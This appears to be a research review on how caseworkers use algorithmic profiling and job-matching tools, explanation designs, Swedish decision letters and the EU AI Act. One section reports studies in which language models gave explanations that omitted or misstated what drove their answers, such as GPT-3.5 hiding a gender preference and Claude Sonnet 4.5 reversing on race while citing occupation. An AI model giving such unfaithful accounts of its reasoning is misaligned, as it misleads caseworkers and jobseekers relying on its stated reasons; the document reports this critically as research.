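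Berman and colleagues describe an earlier Swedish test that compared how well caseworkers and a simple ten-factor model predicted long spells of unemployment. The model correctly identified about 60% of the people who went on to have long spells, while caseworkers identified only about 10%. But the model also wrongly predicted a long spell for about 15% of everyone else, compared with 3% for the caseworkers.

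Suppose 200 of 1,000 jobseekers will have a long spell of unemployment. The model flags 120 of them, plus 120 others, so half of its flags are correct. Caseworkers flag 20 of them, plus 24 others, so 45% of their flags are correct. Caseworkers are nearly as reliable as the model when they predict a long spell, but they rarely predict one. Fribourg's caseworkers were also too optimistic, underestimating the length of unemployment by 82 days on average. An agency that wants to find people at risk early therefore can't depend on caseworkers like these to identify them.

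Combining caseworkers' judgment with the model's predictions should help if caseworkers have information the model lacks. The Swedish agency added caseworkers' ratings of each jobseeker's motivation, social skills and work skills to the simple model, and its predictions didn't improve. That is discouraging, but it tests only whether those ratings help on average. The ratings don't capture specific facts a caseworker may know, such as that someone starts a new job in March.

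Jobseekers themselves may be a better source. When the Danish service trained a model on both records and jobseekers' answers, the most useful input was how long people expected to be unemployed. If a jobseeker wasn't confident of finding work, the model put the risk of continued unemployment at 83%, regardless of their other data. The Swedish service didn't ask jobseekers what they expected. One of its managers told Berman and colleagues that an assessment should rest on "actual data that we actually know", and jobseekers do have a reason to slant their answers when those answers affect their support.

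Caseworkers influence the outcomes they predict, which weakens comparisons like these. Rambjer raises this problem about a German study by van den Berg and colleagues, which compared caseworkers' predictions with an algorithm's and supports the value of algorithmic predictions. If a caseworker expects a jobseeker to find work quickly and rings three employers for her, the prediction may come true because of the calls. This could explain part of the advantage that Fribourg's caseworkers had over their tool.

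### When staff don't know the advice comes from an algorithm

These studies mix the question of whether the advice is good with the question of how staff react to getting it from a machine. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in a Swiss trial of GeoMatch, a tool that recommends the canton where a refugee household should live. This task is closer to job matching than to profiling because the tool predicts how well the same person would do in different places.

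Between January 2020 and June 2023, officers at the State Secretariat for Migration entered each eligible household into the system and received one recommended canton. For a random half of the households, GeoMatch chose the canton to maximise predicted employment. For the other half, the software picked at random among the available places, roughly as Swiss officials usually do. The officers could override any recommendation. The screen looked the same in both cases, and neither the officers nor the refugees knew which method had produced the recommendation.

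The officers followed 97% of the recommendations. Households in the other half spent 22.3% of their first three years in work, and the share was 2.2 percentage points higher in the GeoMatch half. The 95% interval for this difference runs from 0.05 to 4.33 points, so the true gain could be close to zero. After 36 months, 47.7% of households in the other half had an adult in work, and the share was 5.2 points higher in the GeoMatch half. Both halves filled the same share of places in each canton, so the tool can't have produced these gains by sending more people to the cantons with the most jobs.

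The gain is respectable for a tool that used little more than age, sex, marital status, family size, nationality, native language and date of arrival, and had no data on education or occupation. The trial could detect the gain because officers followed the recommendations. The 2005 experiment with SAPS, the programme-selection tool, could not have detected one because Swiss caseworkers largely ignored the tool.

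But half of the recommendations the officers followed were drawn at random, so the 97% figure doesn't show that they recognised good advice. They decide from files without meeting the refugees and rarely have to consider preferences, so they had little basis for overriding a recommendation. A caseworker who meets Marta in person has far more information, and Marta can object.

The officers also couldn't tell when the tool wasn't helping. The gain was indistinguishable from zero for households placed in 2020 and 2021, probably because the model was trained on labour market data from before the pandemic. It was 3.9 points for households placed in 2022 and 2023. Bansak and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, though they had warned that the pandemic might weaken the predictions. Since agreement was 97% over the whole trial, officers must have followed nearly all the recommendations in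 2020 and 2021 too.

The trial is good evidence that matching can help people into work when staff accept the matches, but it can't show whether the officers would have accepted them as readily if the screen had labelled them as produced by an algorithm.

### Relying on a tool without trusting it

Caseworkers in Fribourg disliked their tool. They found the questionnaire slow and repetitive, and most refused to fill it in until supervisors made it nearly compulsory. Yet they then changed how often they met jobseekers because of the tool's output. In Sweden, the tool affected who got support even though caseworkers complained that they couldn't understand its decisions. One told Berman and colleagues, "I absolutely think it is a black box." A survey of either group might have found little trust and led an agency to expect that caseworkers would seldom rely on the tool.

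Formal rules have the most direct support of the possible reasons for this. Fribourg's caseworkers filled in the questionnaire when their supervisors told them to, and Swedish caseworkers needed permission from colleagues elsewhere to override the algorithm in one direction. The rules probably had a large effect on what ended up in the files, though nobody varied them randomly to test this.

Pressure from supervisors is a good explanation for the Fribourg meetings, but it has not been proven. It might also help explain why Swiss caseworkers ignored SAPS eight years earlier. SAPS recommended a programme, and a caseworker who chose another one could always defend her choice. She would find it harder to explain why a jobseeker forecast to be unemployed for 60 days was still out of work on day 200.

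The evidence on workload is weaker still. Time pressure should push caseworkers towards whatever takes the least effort, which could mean accepting a recommendation or never opening it. None of these studies varied caseloads, so they can't show which happens more often.

An agency could test the blame theory fairly cheaply by showing caseworkers the forecast in every case, letting supervisors see it in only a random half, and telling caseworkers which half. If caseworkers held extra meetings with people who had short forecasts only when supervisors could see the forecast, supervision would be the cause. If they held them in both halves, they would have some other reason for favouring people who seem likely to find work soon.

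## Which designs lead caseworkers to rely on good advice and reject bad advice?

An agency can change how the screen presents a forecast, as well as who sees it. Researchers have proposed several designs that should make people examine an output more closely than they would if shown a score with a list of reasons. None of the tests described here involved public caseworkers, and most used lay people on unfamiliar tasks, so they show how people tend to react to a design but not how well it would work in an employment office.

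The most promising design for job matching, and one of the simplest, puts each requirement in the advert next to the line in the CV that meets it. Making people decide before they see the AI's output reduces overreliance, but it hasn't reliably improved their decisions overall.

### Deciding before the score appears

In this design, the caseworker reads the advert and Marta's profile and clicks "suitable", "unsuitable" or "ask Marta". The caseworker sees the tool's score and reasons only after answering, and can still change her answer. By then she has a view of her own to compare with the score, whereas if she saw 0.90 first, she might look only for reasons to agree.

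Researchers call a step like this a cognitive forcing function. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgements.

In *To Trust or to Think*, the best-known test with AI advice, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried three ways of forcing people to think about the advice, one of which made them decide before seeing it. Participants followed wrong recommendations less often than people who saw recommendations with ordinary explanations. But Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, points out that the effect was slight, overall performance did not improve significantly, and participants liked these designs least. The benefit also went mainly to people who enjoy demanding thinking, so a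 similar step in an employment agency might help the most reflective caseworkers but annoy the others.

*First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and made decisions more accurate.

To measure reliance, researchers often have people decide before they see the tool's advice, as Schemmer and colleagues did. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes this sequence as widely adopted. These experiments may understate how readily people follow a tool in an office where the score appears straight away.

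The sequence also leaves a record of how often people adopt recommendations. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment with paid online workers, used the sequence partly to make clear to them that someone was tracking this. In an employment office, the record could make caseworkers more afraid of blame, so the agency would have to decide who may see it.

Another difficulty in job matching is that the caseworker knows the tool recommended every vacancy on the list, even before she sees the scores. The agency could mix in a few vacancies that the tool scored low, but she would then have more adverts to read. Spending 30 seconds on each of ten vacancies would take five minutes of the meeting.

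### Reasons for and against, without a verdict

Miller would remove the recommendation. He compares today's tools to a friend who always tells you what to do and then defends that advice. He prefers a friend who asks what you have in mind and gives you reasons for and against it. When he asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they wanted, only three chose the first.

He calls the second approach evaluative AI. Marta's caseworker might select "freight office" and "warehouse" and see evidence for and against each, with no score ranking them. This should keep the caseworker from fixing on one answer and help her test her own ideas as well as the tool's. The tool may still narrow thousands of options to a manageable set.

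In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that people who used such a design made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who got recommendations, though underreliance rose slightly.

Kornowicz (2024) got a less encouraging result in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income, given 20 facts about each. The error in the table is the squared gap between the estimated probability and the outcome, so someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

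| What participants saw | Average error (lower is better) | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence behind buttons, no recommendation | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in error were not statistically significant, but the groups with evidence clearly took longer than those without it. The design in the last row is closest to Miller's proposal because it let people choose when to look at the evidence. Only 62.6% of that group opened the evidence in every round.

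The buttons may partly explain why the two experiments disagree, because Le and colleagues showed some evidence from the start. Their participants also had easier facts to work with, since these covered six features of a house rather than 20 features of a person.

Kornowicz also asked people how they had reached their estimates. Those without AI help mentioned about three of the individual's characteristics on average, while those with any kind of AI help mentioned two or fewer. A list of evidence may therefore narrow what a caseworker considers, as the disputed degree may have done in Portugal.

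### The same number of mistakes, but different ones

Recommendations can also change how much evidence caseworkers need before they accept a job, and a measure of accuracy may not show this. Suppose two caseworkers each judge 100 suitable and 100 unsuitable jobs. One accepts 93 of the suitable jobs and 31 of the unsuitable ones, while the other accepts 69 suitable jobs and 7 unsuitable ones. Both make 38 mistakes and are equally good at telling suitable jobs from unsuitable ones, but the first accepts jobs on less evidence.

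Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured this threshold separately from the ability to tell right from wrong. Their 290 British participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Depending on their group, they saw a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, a recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations, or evidence without a recommendation.

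Accuracy was about the same in every group. But participants in all three groups with recommendations needed less evidence to say yes than people working alone, and the estimated shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. Those who saw evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as people working alone, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation. That would add more than three minutes over ten vacancies.

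A lower threshold isn't always bad. Participants working alone were cautious, so saying yes more readily may have corrected some of their caution. Whether it harms Marta depends on the consequences of each mistake. A caseworker who wrongly forwards an optional suggestion wastes an hour of Marta's time, but one who wrongly makes the referral compulsory could cause her to lose benefit.

Miller recommends his approach for important, infrequent decisions, when the person deciding has time to explore. Choosing whether Marta should retrain for office work fits that description much better than going through a list of ten vacancies.

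### An explanation the caseworker can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check the answer. In the paper's example, if an AI says only that there is a way through a maze, a person has to solve the maze to check. If the AI also draws the path, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall.

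They sorted 29 earlier tests by whether the explanation made this kind of check possible. In the five tests where it did, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well with only the recommendation and a confidence score.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations counted as checkable. The five successes also came from mazes and question-answering tasks, which have a definite right answer, while the question of whether a job suits Marta is less definite.

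Caseworkers can check parts of a match, however. The screen could list every requirement in the advert and, next to each one, the passage in Marta's CV that meets it, with links to both documents. Where the program finds no such passage, it should display "no match found" rather than omit the requirement, because the caseworker most needs to ask about requirements the CV may not meet. Reading five pairs would probably take the caseworker less than a minute, and the Dutch recruiters said they would compare the CV and the advert anyway.

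The pairs can't show whether the employer would hire Marta or whether she would stay. They also don't have to describe how the program ranked the job. Fok and Weld consider this kind of fidelity largely irrelevant to an individual decision, and I think they are right for this purpose, because the caseworker is checking the match itself. An agency looking for discrimination would still need to know what information the model used to rank jobs.

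*Show me the evidence* (2026) cites a related question-answering experiment in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the model listed its sources. But the reader still has to find the relevant passage in those sources, which a busy caseworker may not do.

### Showing doubt, or withholding the advice

A ranked list looks more certain than it is, because a vacancy that scores 0.71 has to go above one that scores 0.70, although the difference may mean nothing.

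Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues designed a recruitment screen that shows this uncertainty (*Humble AI in the real-world*, 2025). For each candidate, their program repeatedly hides some randomly chosen features and recalculates the score. It then uses the spread of scores to estimate which ranks the candidate could plausibly have. A recruiter might see that someone could be anywhere from 2nd to 35th, instead of seeing only "rank 4". A separate table lists the candidates whose rank is most uncertain, for the recruiter to review by hand.

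The researchers tested this on 16 job descriptions with 1,000 candidates each. Their published figures imply that, for a typical job, the usual top 50 and the top 50 based on average rank shared only about 13 people. The two lists shared 41 people for a pharmaceutical warehouse job and none for one business development job.

That is a good reason to doubt small differences in rank, but it doesn't show that the new lists are better. Hiding features measures how much a score depends on particular entries, and even a very stable score can be wrong. In a simulation where the researchers knew the true order, averaging over the possible ranks brought the list closer to it.

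They also discussed the design with 30 recruiters, HR staff and policy makers. One participant warned that users might blame the candidate for the uncertainty. A label such as "uncertain match" could make Marta look like a risky applicant, when in fact the program has data on few careers like hers. "The system has too little information to rank this job" would be safer. Nobody tested whether the design changed how much people relied on the rankings. Participants also said that recruiters have little time for detailed reviews.

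A confidence score is a simpler option and takes a second to read. *First Impressions* cites an experiment in which such scores helped people adjust their trust to the model's reliability.

The tool could also withhold its recommendation when it is likely to be wrong. Kornowicz describes a 2023 experiment by Ma and colleagues in which people saw recommendations only when the AI was more likely to be correct, but still received explanations. This encouraged people to think more independently and reduced overreliance. Caseworkers would have to assess the other cases without advice, so the extra time needed depends on how many there are.

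### Changing an input, and correcting one

A what-if control lets the caseworker change an entry, such as the distance Marta is willing to travel, and see how the score changes. This is a counterfactual explanation in which the caseworker chooses what to test. If she finds that another ten kilometres would add six suitable jobs, she can ask whether Marta could travel that far.

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reports that static explanations still predominate. Simulation is one of the most common interactive types, but there is little evidence that it improves decisions about jobs. In the closest test, by Benk and Miller, one group received a recommendation and tools for exploring other interpretations. That group lowered its threshold about as much as people who got only the recommendation, so exploring didn't undo the recommendation's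 effect. Ulm University's *Explanatory AI assistant to support job seekers aged 50 and over* describes a planned tool that would let users explore what-if career paths, but gives no results.

Trying different slider settings takes time, and the caseworker has to know which entry is worth changing. She might also mistake the model's output for a fact about employers.

A correction channel lets a caseworker fix a wrong entry in a profile. The program then saves the change and ranks the jobs again. This could take 20 seconds and spare every later colleague the same mistake. The agency should keep a record of changes, since a caseworker could otherwise adjust a profile until her preferred job ranked first.

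There is very little evidence on how users correct an AI system's mistakes. *Let's Get You Hired* (Bhattacharya and Verbert, 2025) interviewed 20 jobseekers while they used a chatbot that assessed their CVs against a job advert. Several said they would correct any misreading in a follow-up message. But the chatbot sometimes forgot details from the CV during long conversations, so a correction made in conversation might not last, while a change to the jobseeker's record would.

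### When a language model writes the reasons

A language model's explanation can be fluent without accurately reflecting what influenced its answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit something that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite something that didn't.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) gives an example of incomplete explanations. GPT-3.5 preferred a female job candidate to a male one. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it still preferred the woman 70% of the time, although she now had the qualities of the candidate it had rejected. Its explanations cited age, skills and traits, but never gender.

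The problem persists in models newer than GPT-3.5. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises experiments in which newer models that write out their reasoning often failed to mention hints that had clearly influenced their answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations do help people predict their behaviour. Yet it includes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that someone earned over $50,000, citing mainly their occupation, but reversed its prediction when the researchers changed the person's race and marital status. Even if explanations are informative on average, they can still mislead a caseworker about a particular jobseeker.

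Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested small open models on encyclopedia entries rather than jobseekers. The models chose one entry and listed what was missing from another. In about 32% of the cases where they named a specific fact, the entry already contained it. Rastogi then added facts that really were missing. In one of three sets of tests, this changed the model's choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, while the other two showed no clear difference. So if a language model rejects a job for Marta because her CV lacks stock-control experience, her caseworker should check whether the CV really lacks it, and shouldn't assume that adding it would change the answer.

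In all these experiments, the model was explaining its own choice. But in a matching tool, a separate program often produces the ranking, so a language model that sees only the CV and the advert can describe the real reasons for the ranking only by luck. It is safer to give the language model the computed feature attribution and ask it only to put the numbers into words. Kornowicz used GPT-4o this way, but participants' estimates didn't improve.

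Even the tone of an explanation can affect decisions. In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025) compared neutral explanations with explanations in other tones, such as formal or humorous. Tone influenced people's opinions on controversial topics regardless of their age or personality. In film recommendations and predictions of reoffending, its effect depended on the user, and older people were more susceptible. Tone carries no information about whether a job suits Marta, so an agency should keep it neutral.

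### Why higher trust scores don't settle the matter

Bhattacharya and Verbert's chatbot uses language models to explain hiring decisions. One model plays a critical recruiter, another plays an encouraging mentor, and a third combines their views. The study's 20 jobseekers rated the chatbot 30% higher on trust and 40% higher on fairness than conventional hiring.

The study compared the chatbot with participants' memories of past applications. Many of those had probably ended in rejection without a reason, so almost any polite and detailed reply would look good by comparison. Bhattacharya and Verbert acknowledge that these memories may have biased the scores. The study also had no group that used the chatbot without explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations contributed to the increase.

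More importantly, the researchers didn't establish which advice was right, include bad advice to see whether people would reject it, or record what participants would have done without the chatbot. Trust scores might have been just as high if the chatbot had told half the participants to apply for jobs they couldn't get.

Like the Estonian caseworkers, many participants trusted the tool because it agreed with them, but agreement is weak evidence that it was right. One participant tested its fairness by asking whether a two-year career break after childbirth would lower a woman's chances. An unbiased answer shows only how the chatbot answers questions about bias. A real test would be to submit two CVs that are identical except for the break and compare their scores.

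Bhattacharya and Verbert suggest that the risk of overreliance was low because participants sounded sceptical. One said, "I will always trust but verify the information." But the experiment didn't measure whether participants verified anything. The system's replies could also take up to a minute, which a caseworker would notice in a short meeting.

### One screen and a missing driving licence

Suppose the tool puts the stock controller's post at the hospital at the top of Marta's list. The advert says that the stock controller drives a van between two sites every day and needs a full driving licence. Marta has only her forklift licence. When she registered, somebody ticked "licence: yes", so the program treats the requirement as met. The screen shows:

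- **Stock controller, hospital:** match score 0.88
- **Main reasons:** stock-control experience, rostering, short commute
- **Licence requirement:** met

The explanation accurately describes what the program did, but Marta can't do the job. The table shows what her caseworker would probably see with each design.

| Design | What the caseworker sees | Does it expose the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement first | The advert and profile, then the score | Only if she notices the van and asks about the licence |
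| Evidence for and against | "For: licence requirement met" | No |
| Requirement beside the CV | "Full driving licence" next to "forklift licence" | Yes, within seconds |
| Range of ranks | "Between 1st and 4th" | No |
| Withheld recommendation | The usual recommendation, because the entry isn't blank | No |
| What-if control | The score after she changes the licence to "no" | Only if she already suspects it |
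| Correction channel | An "edit" button beside "licence: yes" | No, but it lets her fix the entry |
| Text by a language model | "Marta's licence and experience make her a strong match" | Probably not |

The what-if control could mislead the caseworker. In the French formula, a driving licence has a weight of only 0.033. Changing the entry to "no" would lower the score from 0.88 to about 0.85, and the job might still come first. She could easily conclude that the licence hardly matters, even though the hospital would reject Marta without it. The range of ranks is also narrow because hiding an entry with so little weight barely changes the score.

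The comparison with the CV works only if the program quotes the CV itself. If it instead showed the advert's requirement next to the profile entry, the caseworker would see "full driving licence" beside "licence: yes" and have no reason to look further.

Once she has found the error, she can correct the entry. The agency also needs to change the formula so that lacking a compulsory licence rules a job out. If having the licence only adds a few hundredths of a point, the hospital post will stay near the top of Marta's list even after the correction.

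If Marta's CV said "licence" without naming the kind, the comparison would also look fine. Her caseworker would find out only by asking her whether she drives.

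## What explanation is the unemployed person owed?

Marta knows what she can drive, so she could have spotted the wrong licence entry if somebody had shown it to her. Explanations for caseworkers are meant for someone who has the file open and has to decide whether to follow a recommendation. "Main reasons: work history, region" may remind a caseworker which entries to check, but it doesn't show Marta what those entries say. She needs to see what the agency has recorded about her and how that led to the decision, so that she can correct a mistake or appeal.

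### What the Swedish letters told people

Alexander Berman of the University of Gothenburg studied how the Swedish employment service explains its decisions about Prepare and Match, a support programme that its neural network helps to allocate. In *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, he analysed the standard text of the decision letter sentence by sentence to identify what it presents as reasons and what as conclusions. He then compared this with how the agency actually reaches decisions, which he pieced together from public reports and two years of emails with the agency. He didn't interview any jobseekers, so the study doesn't show how they read the letters.

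A letter offering a place first says that the agency has used statistics to assess "how near you are to the job market". It then says that a supervisor at one of the programme's providers will help the jobseeker most, and lists the four factors that contributed most, which in Berman's example are the length of her unemployment, her unemployment history, her city of residence and her working time. A refusal describes the jobseeker as either near to the job market or far from it. The agency sends written reasons for a refusal only on request, so the people most likely to want to appeal have to ask for them first.

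The agency uses "near" to mean roughly how easily someone will find work, but a reader who sees her city on the list could think it means distance. She also can't tell whether living there helped or harmed her chances. The letter lists "unemployment duration" without the figure, so she won't know if the agency has recorded eight months instead of three.

Some of the explanation is misleading as well as vague. The letter introduces the factors with the words "in your case", but the software puts unemployment duration first for everyone. It picks the other three with LIME, a method that builds a simple model to imitate the neural network on similar cases and takes the important factors from that model. The imitation can be wrong, and LIME can give different factors for the same prediction.

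Even if LIME were perfect, the three factors would explain only the estimated chance of finding work, and the decision also depends on how long the person has been unemployed. Berman gives the example of a 50-year-old with a 40% chance of finding work who has been unemployed for two weeks. The system classes him as too near to the job market because he has been unemployed so briefly. If his age lowered his estimated chance a lot, the letter lists age among the reasons, even though it counted in favour of giving him support. He might appeal, arguing that the agency underestimated how hard it is to find work at 50, when the system had already taken that into account.

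The letters don't mention the cut-offs between the groups either. The agency adjusts these partly to keep enrolment within its budget, so a jobseeker can lose a place because a cut-off moved, even though the reasons in her letter are about her circumstances. Berman and colleagues also found that when a case falls close to a cut-off, the system sometimes reverses the decision at random so that the agency can study the programme's effects. This is a good way to do research, but the letter template has room only for the outcome and the factors, so a person refused a place at random would get four reasons that didn't decide her case.

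A caseworker signs the letter to the jobseeker, but the software writes the reasons and the agency tells caseworkers not to change them. If a caseworker learned something important in the meeting, the explanation wouldn't include it.

### Could anyone appeal on the basis of such a letter?

Swedish law lets people appeal decisions that significantly affect their situation. A jobseeker could still appeal after reading one of these letters, but she would have little to base the appeal on.

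Berman compares the employment service's letters with a sample decision in which the Swedish Social Insurance Agency cuts a person's sickness benefit. The agency explains that people qualify for half the benefit only if their work capacity is reduced by at least half, and that this person has managed to work 24 hours a week for more than three months. She can reply that the recorded hours are wrong, or that she managed them only by making herself ill. She can also work out that the decision would have been different if she had worked half-time or less. The employment service's letters don't let their readers do any of this.

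One of the four kinds of improvement Berman suggests is more honest wording. The letter would explain that a statistical tool estimates the need for support, that the agency's current enrolment criteria divide people into three groups, and that the caseworker agrees with the result. He leaves out the list of factors because LIME is unreliable. The new wording would correct the false impression but give the jobseeker even fewer facts to dispute.

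He would also simplify the decision rule by including the length of unemployment in the statistical model instead of weighing it separately. The agency could then tell a jobseeker by letter that their need for support is 4 on a scale from 0 to 10 and that the programme takes people who score from 3 to 7. Jobseekers could learn more if the agency let them ask the system what-if questions, such as whether moving to Stockholm would change the result.

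Berman's last suggestion is to replace the neural network with a model simple enough to explain exactly. The letter could then list three points subtracted for a good local job market, five added for long unemployment and two added for seeking part-time work. If the agency had wrongly recorded that she wanted part-time work, she could spot the mistake and see that correcting it would lower her score from 4 to 2, outside the programme's range.

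The agency might not have to give up much accuracy. In its own tests, a simple linear model classified 66% of cases correctly, compared with 68% for the neural network, and a small decision tree combined with six linear models reached 74%. Denmark has used a tree with five variables, which an agency could print as a flowchart. For a jobseeker who expects to find work within six months, is over 56 and comes from a non-Western country, the explanation might be that these three facts together put her risk of continued unemployment at 64%. Many people would find that offensive, but it is easy to understand, and the jobseeker would at least learn that the agency used her origin and could challenge that.

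### None of the 14 questions got a clear yes

Berman and colleagues also assessed the whole Swedish system, which is in national use, through agency documents and 15 interviews from 2021 with managers, strategists and officials. They asked 14 questions on topics including accuracy, fairness and appeal. The answer was a plain "no" to eight of them, including whether people can understand the explanations in practice and whether caseworkers can oversee the system and decide independently. The answers to three others were unclear. The researchers concluded that the system probably doesn't comply with the law, because the reasons it gives are too vague for the Swedish rules on administrative decisions and because it treats people with similar needs differently depending on disability. No court made that finding.

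The system was also much less accurate for some groups, and the agency didn't tell caseworkers or jobseekers this. Among people who were unemployed six months later, it had classed 72% of those over 50 as needing support, but only 47% of young people. A 22-year-old refused help as "too near" to the job market would have a much better argument against the decision if she knew that the tool missed more than half of the young people who needed support.

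The agency refused to give the researchers access to the model, citing the risk that people would manipulate their answers or attack the system. Berman and colleagues suggest that it may also have withheld the estimated chances to avoid discouraging people. Neither reason justifies hiding from a jobseeker the facts recorded about her. Showing her that the agency has recorded her as seeking part-time work, for example, reveals nothing about the model's weights.

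### What jobseekers wanted from an assessment

The Swedish researchers knew of no study of how jobseekers experienced that system. For *Algorithmic Tools in Public Employment Services*, Scott, Wang and colleagues (2022) held a workshop in Berlin with 13 unemployed migrants aged 27 to 57, most of them refugees. The participants discussed their dealings with the German employment service and reviewed a translation of the questionnaire behind the Dutch profiling tool.

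Most did not object to profiling as long as it helped them find a direction. They assumed the result would resemble the skills assessments they had taken before, and several thought it could motivate them. One warned against using it to push people: "If this is a new way to exert pressure, then it doesn't work." Another expected a low score to make him want to give up. A third said that even a negative assessment would help her learn from her mistakes, but that would require the assessment to identify something she could change.

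They also cared about how the agency delivered the result. One participant would accept criticism if the counsellor spoke to him respectfully and thoroughly. Others had struggled with official German and wanted simpler language or an interpreter. They might not understand a letter about being "near to the job market", even if LIME had chosen the right factors.

The participants were all on an 18-month training course paid for by the employment service, so they had already got support. None had received a profile that affected what support they could get. People whom the agency had turned down might care less about direction and more about being able to appeal. The participants' views are a good guide to how an agency should talk to people, but they can't show what someone needs to contest a refusal.

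### Looking at the recommendation together

A proposal from the German matching project could meet some of these wishes. Bauer and colleagues want the caseworker and jobseeker to examine a recommendation together, an idea borrowed from shared decision-making in medicine, where doctor and patient discuss the options and choose together. They argue that explaining the system only to the caseworker would increase the caseworker's advantage, because the jobseeker would face both an official and a computer she didn't understand.

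This should work well for mistakes that Marta has no reason to hide, such as the wrong licence entry or the rostering experience missing from her profile.

The comparison with medicine no longer holds when people are penalised for refusing. A patient doesn't normally lose her income for turning down an operation. A Swedish jobseeker could turn down Prepare and Match, but Berman and colleagues note that this might put her unemployment benefit at risk, so she could want to contest the decision even in a positive letter. In Poland, people formally had to consent to profiling, but according to Scott and colleagues, those who refused lost their status as unemployed, and with it their access to public healthcare.

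Suppose Marta's caseworker shows her the night picker job and asks whether it makes sense to her. Marta is worried about the lifting. If she says no, the caseworker might report that she refused suitable work. If she explains about her back, the caseworker may take the job off the list, but may also record a health problem that lowers her score in a profiling tool or raises doubts about whether she is available for work. Marta may decide it is safer to agree. Her agreement then looks to the caseworker like confirmation that the job suits her, even though it is a bad match.

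The caseworkers Bauer and colleagues interviewed wanted to tell jobseekers that the recommendations are not binding. That is necessary, but Marta also needs to know that her answer can't be used against her later. The agency could promise that nothing she says about a suggestion will count as a refusal, and require a separate written notice before any job becomes compulsory. It could also send her the list before the meeting, so she doesn't have to think of her objections while an official waits.

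Nobody has tested whether the written promise would make people speak more freely. The agency could give it to a random half of its jobseekers and count the objections each half raises. If people with the promise object to twice as many suggestions, much of the other group's agreement probably came from fear.

### What the EU's AI Act will require

Jobseekers in the European Union will get stronger rights under the AI Act, which became law in 2024. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists the uses that count. One entry covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that target job adverts or evaluate candidates. Another covers systems that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential public benefits and services. Bauer and colleagues class their matching prototype as high-risk. A profiling tool that helps decide who gets benefits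 would fall under the second entry. A tool that only allocates training places would do so only if such a place counts as an essential service, which is less clear.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, even if a caseworker makes the final choice. Legally, profiling goes beyond predicting unemployment and includes any automated use of personal data to evaluate things such as a person's work performance, interests or behaviour. A program that only copies requirements from an advert into a database doesn't evaluate anyone, but one that ranks vacancies for Marta by her skills and clicks almost certainly profiles her.

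The duties that matter most here are split between the provider, which develops the system, and the agency that uses it. An agency that builds its own tool has both sets of duties.

| Article | Main requirement | What it could do for Marta |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The provider explains the system's accuracy, its limits and how to interpret its output | Her caseworker could learn that it works less well for some groups |
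| 14 | The system's design lets people understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override it | Her caseworker can reject a bad result |
| 26 | The agency puts competent, trained staff with real authority in charge of oversight, and tells people when the system helps make decisions about them | She finds out that software was involved |
| 27 | A public body assesses the risks to fundamental rights before using the system | The agency has to consider people like her before the rollout |
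| 86 | The agency explains the system's role and the main elements of a decision to a person who asks | She can demand reasons |

Article 86 is the one Marta could use herself. It applies when the agency bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation has to be "clear and meaningful", and the Swedish letters probably wouldn't qualify, since they omit the cut-offs between acceptance and refusal. The article would help her much less with a vacancy that the system ranked two-hundredth, because she wouldn't know about it and nobody separately decided to withhold it.

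She will also have to wait, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties. The law firm summary *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from Cuatrecasas, gives the new date for employment and other systems in Annex III as 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same date. The European Union attributes the postponement, in the amendment's preamble, to late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the other four articles, but it depends on a system being classed as high-risk, so a jobseeker would probably struggle to use it before December 2027.

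Agencies may have longer to comply for tools already in use. As adopted in 2024, the act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make existing high-risk systems comply, or sooner if a system's design changed significantly. An agency that launched a matching tool in 2025 and did not significantly change its design could therefore use it for years without meeting the rules that apply to new tools.

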